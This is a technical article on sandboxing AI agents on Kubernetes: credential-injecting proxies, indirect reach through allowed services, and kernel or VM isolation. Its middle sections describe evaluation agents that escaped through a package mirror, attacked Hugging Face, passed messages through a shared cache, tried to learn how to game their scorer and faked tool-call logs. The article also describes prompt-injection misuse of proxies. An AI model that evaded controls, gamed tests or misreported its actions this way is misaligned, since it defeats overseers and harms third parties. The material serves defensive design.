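Some connections fail even when the certificate is in place, because the program accepts only one particular certificate for the site or the service requires the client to present a certificate of its own. OpenShell lets an operator exempt a destination from decryption, but the proxy then can't check individual requests to it or add placeholder credentials to them.

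A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every secret in it. Freestyle, which hosts virtual machines for agents, warns that HTTPS inspection exposes credentials, cookies and message bodies in plain text. An attacker who takes over a proxy serving many sandboxes may gain more than one who takes over a single agent.

Bugs in the proxy can also expose secrets. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws in Tracekit Box, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record showed only the right one. Ghosh fixed all nine. Tracekit Box also limits this risk by decrypting only connections to hosts that need a credential, unless the operator asks for more, so the proxy cannot apply method or path rules to connections it doesn't decrypt.

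### How a proxy adds a credential

Agents often get credentials as environment variables or files, which any program in the sandbox can read and send elsewhere. Short-lived tokens, which a workload commonly receives after proving its identity, reduce the damage from a stolen credential. But as Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) points out, many services don't support this exchange.

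Credential injection keeps the real secret out of the sandbox altogether. For the payments agent's GitHub token, it could work as follows:

1. The operator stores the token outside the sandbox and lists the exact destinations that may receive it.
2. The sandbox starts with a placeholder, a meaningless string, in the environment variable where programs expect the token.
3. A script puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the token.
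4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks whether the network rules allow it.
5. The proxy checks separately whether the token may go to that destination.
6. If both answers are yes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request over its own encrypted connection.

NVIDIA's *Providers* describes the two checks as independent in OpenShell. Even if the network policy allows a script to reach `uploads.example.com`, the proxy refuses a request that sends the GitHub placeholder there, because the token's list contains only GitHub's hosts. The proxy also refuses requests with expired or unknown placeholders.

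Requests to AWS need a different method because they carry a signature made with the secret key, not the key itself. OpenShell's proxy re-signs them with the real key. Placeholder injection does not work for traffic the proxy can't read as HTTP, which includes most database connections. If the payments agent needs to query a database, a tool server behind the gateway could hold the password.

A proxy also has to limit where in a request it replaces placeholders. If it replaced them everywhere, an agent could put one in the text of a public issue, and the proxy would publish the token. Tracekit Box replaces a placeholder only in one chosen header, and it blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it decrypts. It also removes the secret from replies in case the service repeats it.

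OpenShell supports more services because it also replaces placeholders in web addresses and, if the operator allows it, in request bodies. But it does not edit replies, so if a service repeated the requested address in an error message, the agent could read the secret.

### Cloudflare, Tracekit Box and OpenShell

| | Cloudflare outbound Workers | Tracekit Box | OpenShell on Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
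| What the sandbox holds | No credential | A placeholder | A placeholder |
| Where the proxy runs | On the same machine, outside the sandbox | On the host, outside the virtual machine | In a separate pod |
| How it covers outbound traffic | Intercepts ports 80 and 443 only | The virtual machine has no network card | A NetworkPolicy allows only the connection to the proxy's pod |
| Where the secret may go | Wherever the operator's code sends it | One header, on exact hosts | Listed hosts, ports and paths |

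Cloudflare's outbound Workers are small JavaScript programs that receive a sandbox's web requests. They can log, change or refuse each request, and they can look up a different credential for each sandbox. The operator can also change the rules during a session, for example by letting a sandbox reach GitHub and a package registry while it installs dependencies, then removing that access before the agent starts work.

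Traffic on ports other than 80 and 443 never goes through these programs, so an operator has to block it separately. Cloudflare does not intercept HTTPS from its ordinary containers, as opposed to its sandboxes, unless the operator turns interception on. Without interception, a rule that allows only GET would miss most web traffic. Cloudflare calls the added delay "extremely minimal" but gives no figure.

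Tracekit Box runs each job in a microVM. The microVM has no network card, only a direct link to the host, where a proxy looks up names and opens connections. The agent therefore can't send DNS queries, which OpenAI's agent used to reach an outside chatbot. The proxy refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service even if the operator has allowlisted them. By default, a request to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

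All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, in 28.5 seconds including startup. In one, a test server received the real secret while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked a placeholder in the wrong header. The checks were scripted, and Ghosh says nobody has yet put a capable agent in the box and told it to escape. He has not benchmarked the proxy's speed, and Tracekit Box has no Kubernetes integration yet.

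Ghosh writes that, as far as he knows, no other agent sandbox lets an agent use credentials while keeping them out of the sandbox, but NVIDIA's documentation describes this feature in OpenShell.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) adapt OpenShell so that the agent and the proxy run in separate hardware-isolated virtual machines. In the original OpenShell, they explain, a small process called the broker runs in the sandbox, starts the agent and intercepts its attempts to open connections. The broker passes each attempt to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connection. An outer network fence blocks every route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

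The broker shares the sandbox with the agent, so a compromised agent might take it over. The agent would still have no direct route to the internet, because the fence does not depend on the broker. But the broker identifies which program made each request, so rules for particular programs would no longer be reliable.

On Kubernetes, NVIDIA puts the supervisor in its own pod and relies on a NetworkPolicy for network isolation, much as Waldrep did with Pipelock, so the isolation depends on the cluster's network plugin. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent, and the workload ends if the supervisor does not recover in time.

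NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox. When Red Hat tested OpenShell in July 2026, the proxy and supervisor still shared a kernel with the agent. Without involving a model, Red Hat ran a command that tried to send secrets out. OpenShell blocked it, while the same command succeeded in a pod without OpenShell. But a separate attack on the shared kernel compromised the node. Moving the supervisor to another pod on the same node does not by itself give it a separate kernel.

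### Theft and misuse

Suppose the operator lets the payments agent push to the checkout repository, and an attacker injects an instruction to push a harmful change. The agent sends the push with its placeholder. The destination and path are on the list, so the proxy adds the real token and GitHub accepts the change. The attacker gets the same result as if the agent had held the token. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy has used its authority for someone who should not have it.

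Injecting credentials at the proxy still limits what an attacker can do. A stolen token works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, but an attacker who controls an agent behind a proxy can use the token only for requests the proxy allows, and only until the operator stops the agent. The operator can also log every use at the proxy.

Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock's guarantees do not cover misuse of authorised services. Ghosh likewise says that Tracekit Box controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them.

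An agent that can use a credential through the proxy can also sometimes steal one. Some services let a caller with a valid credential create another, and the agent could read the new one in the reply because the proxy can only remove secrets it already has. NVIDIA's example policy for pushing code allows every method on every API path under the repository, including the paths for access key settings. To prevent this, an operator can exclude those paths or use a token that can't change such settings.

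An agent might also use an attacker's credential, for example to send company data to the attacker's account on a permitted service. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would forward this credential unchanged. Cloudflare's example code overwrites the credential header on every request, so a token that a script puts there never reaches the service. Overwriting the header is enough only if the service does not accept credentials anywhere else in the request.

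People can also undo this protection by giving the agent the credential. NVIDIA's tutorial on pushing to GitHub first has the user store a token outside the sandbox, but later tells them to paste it into the conversation with the agent. Once the token is in the agent's context, a prompt injection could make the agent reveal it. The tutorial mentions automatic credential injection as an alternative only at the end.

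The safest arrangement for the payments agent is to give the proxy a token that can only read the checkout repository. The agent can then propose changes as pull requests through the tool gateway.

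## Indirect reach through an allowed service

A sandbox without internet access can still reach the internet if code inside it can misuse a service that has access. A workload's indirect reach is the set of systems it can get to through the services it may contact. The payments agent's sandboxes have this problem. They can connect only to the package mirror, but the mirror needs internet access to download packages.

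### Mapping who can reach whom

An operator can work out indirect reach by listing which components may open connections to which others. If nobody has written an egress policy for the mirror, the list for the payments example looks like this:

```text
agent          -> cluster DNS, gateway, model endpoint
sandbox        -> package mirror
gateway        -> tool servers
tool servers   -> API server
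cluster DNS    -> outside DNS servers
package mirror -> cluster DNS, API server, metadata service,
                  any internet host
```

This is a directed graph in which each arrow is a permitted connection. To compute a sandbox's reach, the operator chooses a set *C* of services that an attacker might be able to misuse, then follows every path whose intermediate services all belong to *C*. If *C* is empty, the sandbox reaches only the mirror. If *C* contains just the mirror, the sandbox also reaches the API server, the metadata service and the whole internet, so a single flaw in the mirror is enough to expose all three. The agent can send requests of its own choosing to the API server only if *C* contains both the gateway and a tool server.

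Changing the mirror's outgoing connections changes the result:

| Mirror's outgoing connections | What a sandbox can reach by misusing the mirror |
|---|---|
| Anything (no egress policy) | API server, metadata service, unprotected pods, any internet host |
| Package registries only | Those registries, and DNS if the mirror looks up names |
| None | Nothing beyond the mirror |

An attacker can use the mirror's connections without taking it over. In a type of flaw called server-side request forgery, a client gets a service to send a request to an address the client chose. Mirrors are natural targets because they normally fetch files for clients. A NetworkPolicy won't catch this because it checks each connection separately, and the network allows both the sandbox to contact the mirror and the mirror to contact the internet.

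### OpenAI's evaluation environment

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their environment through a package service. OpenAI's technical report, released that August, describes that environment. Each run had its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. To keep containers away from public package sites, OpenAI had them install packages from internal mirrors. One of these mirrors was Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. Some workloads could also read web pages through an internal service called WebCache.

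The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of these tasks remain unsolved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI had turned off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them.

Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory did, so a flaw in Artifactory could give every container a way out.

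### Warnings from April to July

Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet through a request forgery flaw. Around that time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents.

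Some agents were allowed to read the web through WebCache. On 26 May, they used it to write to Hugging Face with credentials they had found exposed online, and set up a small web proxy there. WebCache evidently forwarded requests that changed data on other sites, which is rarely necessary for reading web pages.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited a flaw in how Artifactory checked tokens and turned the shared credential into administrator access. They then installed plug-ins that ran commands inside the service. The next day, a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was probing network ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation could continue.

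The agents kept going until Artifactory became unavailable on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline and built a replacement. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

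These repairs dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about, but Artifactory could still connect to the internet. On 6 July, the new instance blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. About 35 hours later, an agent used a different flaw to reach a public bug tracker.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, as described earlier, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from an agent with root access in its sandbox's virtual machine. The agent could not use its root access to switch off those controls, but it got out through Artifactory while they were still on.

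Over the next four days, agents moved from exposed user accounts into Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with other agents |
| 11 July, early morning | Used unsafe processing of uploaded data to read a production server's credentials |
| 11 July, afternoon | Ran commands on a production server through a template injection flaw |
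| 11 July, near midnight | Used a stolen credential to list the contents of a Kubernetes cluster with administrator-level read access |
| 12 July | Created a privileged pod in a connected cluster, copied private data and joined Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July | Downloaded private source code |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from the first command in a single pod to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face found the only customer content they accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets.

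The two main accounts of the agents' motive differ. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their account is probably better on this point because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass their test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

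Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, more than eleven days after the first exit. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own secrets store and took over a node in its Kubernetes service. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped connect the incidents.

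### Controls that held for a time

Several controls worked as intended, but agents got past most of them by another route. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, found the compromise. The other results in this table come from OpenAI's report.

| Control | What it stopped or found | What it missed |
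|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network rules | A direct connection by an agent with root access | Requests that Artifactory sent on an agent's behalf |
| Request limits on the rebuilt Artifactory | Three attempts to reach outside addresses | A flaw that OpenAI did not yet know about |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Port probing on 27 June and unusual identity requests on 19 July | Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert |
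| Hugging Face's cluster permissions | One agent's attempt to read Kubernetes Secrets with a node's credential | Other agents read Secrets with different stolen credentials |
| Hugging Face's network limits on its source code | Access from outside its private network | Agents joined that network with a stolen key |
| Hugging Face's anomaly detection | The compromise itself | Agents had already taken credentials and data |
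| Isolation between customers at the cloud company Modal | Any spread beyond one customer's container | That customer's application required no login |

Some failures at Hugging Face match risks that Kubernetes operators can reduce with ordinary settings. SC Media's commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* lists exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. According to OpenAI's report, a script on the compromised workers collected temporary node credentials from the metadata service. An egress policy blocking that service would have removed one source of credentials, though it would not have stopped the first command from running.

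OpenAI and the independent investigators disagree about the logs. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. One transcript showed a harmless command, but the output came from a hidden command. All the cases they found were small tests. Still, an operator should not rely only on logs from a component that the agent might be able to replace. Investigators can check those logs against records from a gateway or firewall outside the sandbox.

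### Agents that share a service

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but they all used the same Artifactory instance, which did not hide one client's activity from another. Agents could tell from its cache that others were installing packages, even before any of them left a message.

One sandbox can leave data in a shared service, and another can collect it later. A graph of permitted connections doesn't show this channel, because both sandboxes have arrows pointing to the service and no path leads from one sandbox to the other. For every shared service, the operator therefore has to check whether one client can change anything that another client can read.

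In May, agents used the shared credential to write their messages as files, without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI rebuilt the service without that credential, the agents created folders and put the messages in the folder names. Wijk and colleagues report that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Removing the credential didn't close the channel, because installing a package could itself leave something in the shared cache.

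OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most had reason to look for help, since the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The message board made the defenders' job harder because every agent that read about a flaw could use it. If only one agent in 1,000 can find a particular flaw, isolating the agents limits its use to that one. On 11 July, for example, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds left other work to join in. Some agents also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

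Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents to analyse most of this material, and warn that those agents were often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the activity. The totals are therefore better evidence of the scale of the activity than of what each agent did.

Messages can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found encryption keys and code that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent is therefore not enough if its files remain in a service that other agents use.

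The payments agent's sandboxes could have the same problem on a smaller scale. A script that reads one customer's logs could leave data in the mirror for a script working for someone else. A compromised agent could also spread a prompt injection by leaving text there that another agent reads and follows, without any direct connection between them. The operator can give each session its own mirror, or use a mirror whose contents never change in response to a client's request.

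### Explanations for the escape

Some security engineers blame the escape on bad engineering. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI did not build the sandbox for hostile code. OpenAI isolated the agents but let them all reach a shared component with network access. He contrasts this with web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox and add more layers to limit the damage.

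OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this criticism. Agents had reached the internet through Artifactory six weeks before the July escape. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using it to move through the network, but OpenAI resumed the evaluations without closing Artifactory's route to the internet. An operator could have avoided these mistakes without special knowledge of AI.

The agents' ability to find new flaws also mattered. They found flaws that the maker of a commercial product did not know about, and another within two days of the fix. Willison notes that JFrog credited OpenAI in its release notes with reporting eight vulnerabilities. Many companies run a package server that can reach the internet and assume that an attacker would need a long time to break into it. That assumption is weaker when thousands of agents can search for flaws at once and share what they find.

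GitLab, which sells software development tools, blames the way people write allowlists. Its *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that engineers usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it and give less thought to what the listed service can contact. An agent that takes over a listed service can use that service's connections as well as its own.

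This is a good criticism of how people write allowlists, but not a reason to abandon them. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the agent's direct connection on 9 July. Without those rules, the agent would not have needed a flaw in Artifactory. The list was too narrow because it restricted what the sandbox could contact but not what Artifactory could contact.

OpenAI emphasises that the models ran without the safeguards in its products. Its later tests, described earlier with application-level controls, suggest that those safeguards would have made such an attack much less likely. The route through Artifactory would still have been open. The first known attempt to get out that way, on 8 May, came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet rather than taking a hacking test. This shows that an agent can look for a way out during ordinary work, but not that the safeguards would have failed, since training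 runs often lack them too.

In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, calls for security boundaries in the infrastructure, outside the agent's reasoning. Amazon sells that infrastructure, but the events of 9 July support his view. Safeguards on the model affect how often an agent tries to escape, and their absence helps explain why so many agents tried. But the network determines whether an attempt can succeed, so bad network design is the best explanation for why the agents could escape.

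### Restricting the package service

GitLab recommends four measures for a package service that untrusted code can reach:

- Block the service's administration and token paths, which a program that only downloads files never needs.
- Limit the service's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual activity, such as long connections, large uploads and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
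- Protect it as if it were directly on the internet.

GitLab and OpenAI describe the escape differently, and the difference affects which measure matters most. GitLab describes a single escape, within an hour, that combined the request forgery flaw with the flaw in token checking. According to OpenAI, agents exploited the token flaw on 26 June, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable path before the July evaluations began, and agents then escaped through a separate flaw. OpenAI's account is more reliable because it comes from the company's own records. It means that OpenAI had already applied part of GitLab's first measure, and agents still escaped within two days.

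Limiting the service's outgoing connections would have done more, because it works even against unknown flaws. If Artifactory had been able to contact only a few registries, a request to any other website would have failed no matter how the agent sent it. The firewall that enforces this limit has to be outside the package service, or someone who takes over the service could remove it. The protection also depends on which sites are allowed. Hugging Face is a common source of models and datasets, so an operator who mirrors files from it would have to allow connections to the site the agents attacked. An allowed registry that accepts uploads at the same address as downloads could also receive stolen data.

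On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers as a first step, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. Its longer-term design bans high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, whether directly or through another service. OpenAI also requires two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network rules.

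A second layer helps only if it doesn't have the same exception as the first. In July, a second firewall around the sandbox would also have had to allow Artifactory so the agents could install packages, and a request sent through Artifactory would have passed both firewalls. The second layer also has to restrict the connections Artifactory itself makes.

OpenAI's design leaves one exception for high-risk workloads, a cached internet service that some tasks need. If the service returns only stored pages, an agent cannot send anything out by using it in the intended way. If it fetches live pages, an agent can put data in the address of each page it requests, and agents had already misused WebCache in May. OpenAI permits live fetching for other workloads only case by case. On 20 September, after OpenAI had described these changes, an agent in a training run still got out through a DNS resolver,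 another allowed service with its own route to the internet.

Monitoring can shorten an incident if people act on the alerts. OpenAI says its current system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when people had the right information but let the evaluation continue.

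### A mirror with no way out

The payments team can remove the mirror's route to the internet completely by splitting its work between two programs. An importer with internet access downloads approved packages, checks them and writes them to a storage volume. The mirror serves files from that volume, which it can read but not change. This policy lets sandboxes connect to the mirror and gives the mirror no outgoing connections:

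```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: closed-mirror
  namespace: packages
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: package-mirror
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: sandboxes
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080
```

The policy lists egress as a type but contains no egress rules, so the mirror can reply to sandboxes but cannot open connections. The sandboxes and the agent must not have permission to create policies in this namespace, because another policy could allow more connections.

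The importer must not fetch packages just because the sandboxes request them. If the mirror passed it the name of every missing package, the two programs together would act as an ordinary mirror, and scripts could send data out in the package names. When a script needs a new library, the agent can request it through the tool gateway, and a person can approve it.

| Remedy | What a sandbox can reach by misusing the mirror | Messages between sandboxes | Main cost |
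|---|---|---|---|
| Block unused paths (GitLab) | Anything the mirror can contact, if another flaw exists | Still possible | Little upkeep |
| Limit the mirror to registries (GitLab) | Those registries | Still possible | Keeping the list current |
| Two network layers and no transitive access (OpenAI) | Nothing outside, if the rules also cover the mirror | Still possible through shared services | Two sets of rules to maintain |
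| A read-only mirror with no onward route | Nothing beyond the mirror | Not possible through the stored packages | New packages arrive late |

The closed mirror suits the payments agent because its diagnostic scripts probably need only a few libraries. It would be less convenient for a coding agent that works on many projects. Fixes for vulnerable packages also arrive late unless someone runs the importer often. A script that can't find a library in the mirror may try to download it from somewhere else, so the other routes out of the sandbox have to be closed too.

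A flaw in the mirror could still let one sandbox interfere with another. An attacker who took over the mirror could serve altered packages from memory, even though the stored files were read-only. Restarting the mirror from a clean image between sessions would limit how long the tampering lasts, and checking packages against a list of known hashes inside each sandbox would help detect it.

### The model endpoint

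The payments agent can work without a connected mirror, but it needs its model. Unless the company runs the model itself, the agent must connect to an outside provider, which may receive anything the agent reads. The sandboxes don't need this connection, but the output of their scripts returns to the agent and becomes part of its next request to the model. Data can therefore travel from a sandbox to the provider without a network route between them.

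After data reaches the provider, an attacker still needs a way to collect it, such as their own account with the same provider. Anthropic's case of files leaving a sandbox through the company's own API shows that this risk is real.

Some model services can also search the web, open pages or call other tools from the provider's servers. If the payments agent can turn these features on, it can reach the internet indirectly, even though its pod can contact only the model endpoint. An injected instruction could then have the provider open an attacker's web page with stolen data in the URL. The company's firewall would record only an encrypted request to the model.

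Services that store files or past conversations can also connect agents that share an account. One agent could leave a file that another opens later, much as agents did in Artifactory. Giving unrelated agents separate accounts or projects would reduce this risk if the provider keeps their stored data apart.

An operator can narrow the channel with a model proxy in its own pod:

1. The proxy holds the company's key and overwrites any credential in the agent's request.
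2. It accepts only the path for generating text and refuses those for uploading files or managing the account.
3. It removes options that would let the provider search the web or call outside tools.
4. It limits the size and number of requests, and logs them outside the agent's pod.

The agent's egress policy then allows traffic to the proxy instead of the model endpoint. The provider still receives what the agent sends, but an attacker has no obvious place to collect it. Because the proxy connects to the outside, its own egress needs limits, as a package mirror's does. It should be able to contact only the model endpoint.

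Running an open model inside the cluster is the only way to close the connection completely. The model server needs no outgoing connections, so the path from the agent ends there. Hugging Face ran its own model during the investigation for a different reason. According to SC Media, it used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure because the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack data. A company that runs its own model must pay for and maintain the hardware, and it gives up models offered only as a service. Most teams will therefore keep the model endpoint on the allowlist.

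## Isolation from the host that enforces the rules

On most clusters, each node's kernel enforces the network policies for the pods it runs. A script confined to its sandbox can't change those policies, but one that takes over the node can delete them or bypass them by using the node's own network connection.

A compromised node also exposes its other pods. Superuser, an online magazine about open infrastructure, describes how an attacker who reaches the host's kernel can move to other workloads and to the control plane, the components that manage the cluster. In the payments example, the attacker could read the service account token of any tool server on the same node as the sandbox and use it to rescale checkout without going through the gateway. Only the admission policy might still block the change.

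A network policy is therefore only as strong as the boundary between the pod and its node, unless a second control outside the node also limits traffic. For example, on 9 July 2026, OpenAI's outbound rules, enforced outside the node, blocked a direct connection by an agent with root access in its sandbox's virtual machine.

A cloud firewall can provide this second control, but it has to let the node contact the API server and download container images, so an attacker who controls the node keeps that access. The payments team should therefore run its sandboxes on dedicated nodes, separate from the gateway and the tool servers, and make each sandbox harder to escape.

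### From a shared kernel to a virtual machine

An ordinary container is a group of processes that the host's kernel isolates from other processes. The threat model of containerd, which runs containers on many Kubernetes nodes, lists the kernel features involved. Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, limit what a process can see. Control groups limit its use of processor time and memory. Seccomp restricts the system calls, or requests to the kernel, that it can make, and AppArmor or SELinux can further restrict its access to files and other resources.

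Code in the container makes system calls to the same kernel that enforces these rules. To escape, an attacker needs either a flaw in that kernel or a careless setting, such as a writable folder shared with the host. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that models in a March 2026 benchmark by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford escaped from misconfigured containers but solved no kernel-level case. OpenAI's July incident, however, did include a kernel-level escalation.

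gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts every system call the container makes. It handles most calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host. To reach the node, an attacker usually has to break the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that this smaller set of calls can trigger. The Sentry can have flaws too, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found some in gVisor's network code.

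Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel controls the virtual machine but not the node. The attacker could then try to attack the hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines separate, or a program on the host that gives the virtual machine files or network access.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its serverless computing services, can run such a virtual machine. Kata can use Firecracker, QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor for this, though people often list Firecracker as an alternative to Kata. Firecracker emulates only a few simple devices, which leaves less host software for an attacker to target. Ghosh chose it for Tracekit Box for this reason, and because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

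| | What the script's system calls reach | What an attacker has to break to reach the node |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or a careless setting |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | The second kernel, then usually the host's kernel |
| Kata Containers | The virtual machine's own kernel | That kernel, then the hypervisor or a host program that serves the virtual machine |
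| Firecracker microVM | The virtual machine's own kernel | The same as for Kata, but with fewer emulated devices to attack |

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) details the test in which an attack on the shared kernel got past OpenShell. The attack used a flaw that lets a program alter the host's cached copies of files. The flaw had been in Linux kernels since 2017, so even a fully updated node could have been vulnerable for years. The attack failed inside a Kata virtual machine. Red Hat sells a product based on Kata, but it published its scripts so that others can repeat the test.

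Virtual machines on the same node can still share storage. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines how information leaks between workloads through the host's cached files. Kata has to make a container's files visible inside the virtual machine, and in one common arrangement a program on the host handles every file operation. With Firecracker, Kata typically provides a virtual disk instead. The sharing then happens below the level of files, but the host may still cache the data. Such leaks are less serious than control of the node, but they still matter if the node handles several customers' data.

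With gVisor or Kata, the node still enforces the pod's network policies, but from outside the isolation boundary. A script with root access in a Kata virtual machine can change the virtual machine's network settings but not the node's rules. The boundary doesn't filter traffic by itself, so a Kata pod without an egress policy can still send data anywhere.

### Start-up times and running costs

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection for agents on Kubernetes, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads took about 20 to 40% longer, which hardly affected these agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. A script that searches gigabytes of logs would slow down more noticeably.

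Published figures for Kata are less useful. In a web-server test in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had the lowest throughput at almost every file size, and runc, the standard program for starting ordinary containers, generally had the highest. But the study also found runc slower than Docker, which normally uses runc itself. Its low ranking of Kata is plausible, but its measurements don't reliably show how much slower Kata is.

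A Firecracker virtual machine boots in about 110–200 milliseconds at the median, according to tianpan.co's *The warm sandbox pool* (2026), a practitioner's blog post. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) compared Firecracker with QEMU on two unikernels, which are programs bundled with only the parts of an operating system they need. Firecracker started them 2.2 and 1.5 times as fast, but took 3.8 and 29.1 times as long to remove them. Over the whole cycle, it used 18% less energy for one and 5% less for the other. A platform that creates a virtual machine for every script should therefore measure removal time as well as start-up time.

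Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel, so an operator who replaces containers with Linux virtual machines may fit fewer sandboxes on each node. *Nanvix* (2026) proposes an operating system in which an application's virtual machine relies on a separate one for system services. The application's virtual machine used roughly a tenth of the memory that a small Linux virtual machine needed for the same program.

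Downloading and loading software often takes much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started an ordinary container with three Python libraries on a machine that had no copy of its image. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the libraries took 15.0 seconds, and starting the container and importing the libraries took 2.1. Keeping the image on the node would save far more time than choosing a faster type of isolation.

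Importing the libraries can be slow even when they are already on disk. In another of their tests, importing one library took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds if Python had to compile it first. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a container's memory with the library already loaded, took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds. They found that restore time increases steadily with size:

*restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB*

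A 100 MB snapshot would therefore take about 0.63 seconds. Putting every library into one large snapshot would slow down every script, even those that need only one library. Sivaraman and colleagues instead look for a set of smaller snapshots that comes close to minimising the total start-up time of past scripts within a storage limit. They account for each library's load time, size and dependencies, because counting only which libraries scripts often use together would leave out load time.

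In their data, the agent imported new packages after its first step in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions. A team can't always predict which libraries a diagnosis will need, so with the payments team's closed mirror, some scripts will fail until someone approves a new package.

*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs impose too much overhead on a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes confining such programs with Linux features that don't need administrator rights, and aims for start-up in under 10 milliseconds. The program would still use the host's kernel, so this approach leaves kernel flaws open to attack. The approach suits short tasks with trusted code better than scripts that an attacker may have influenced.

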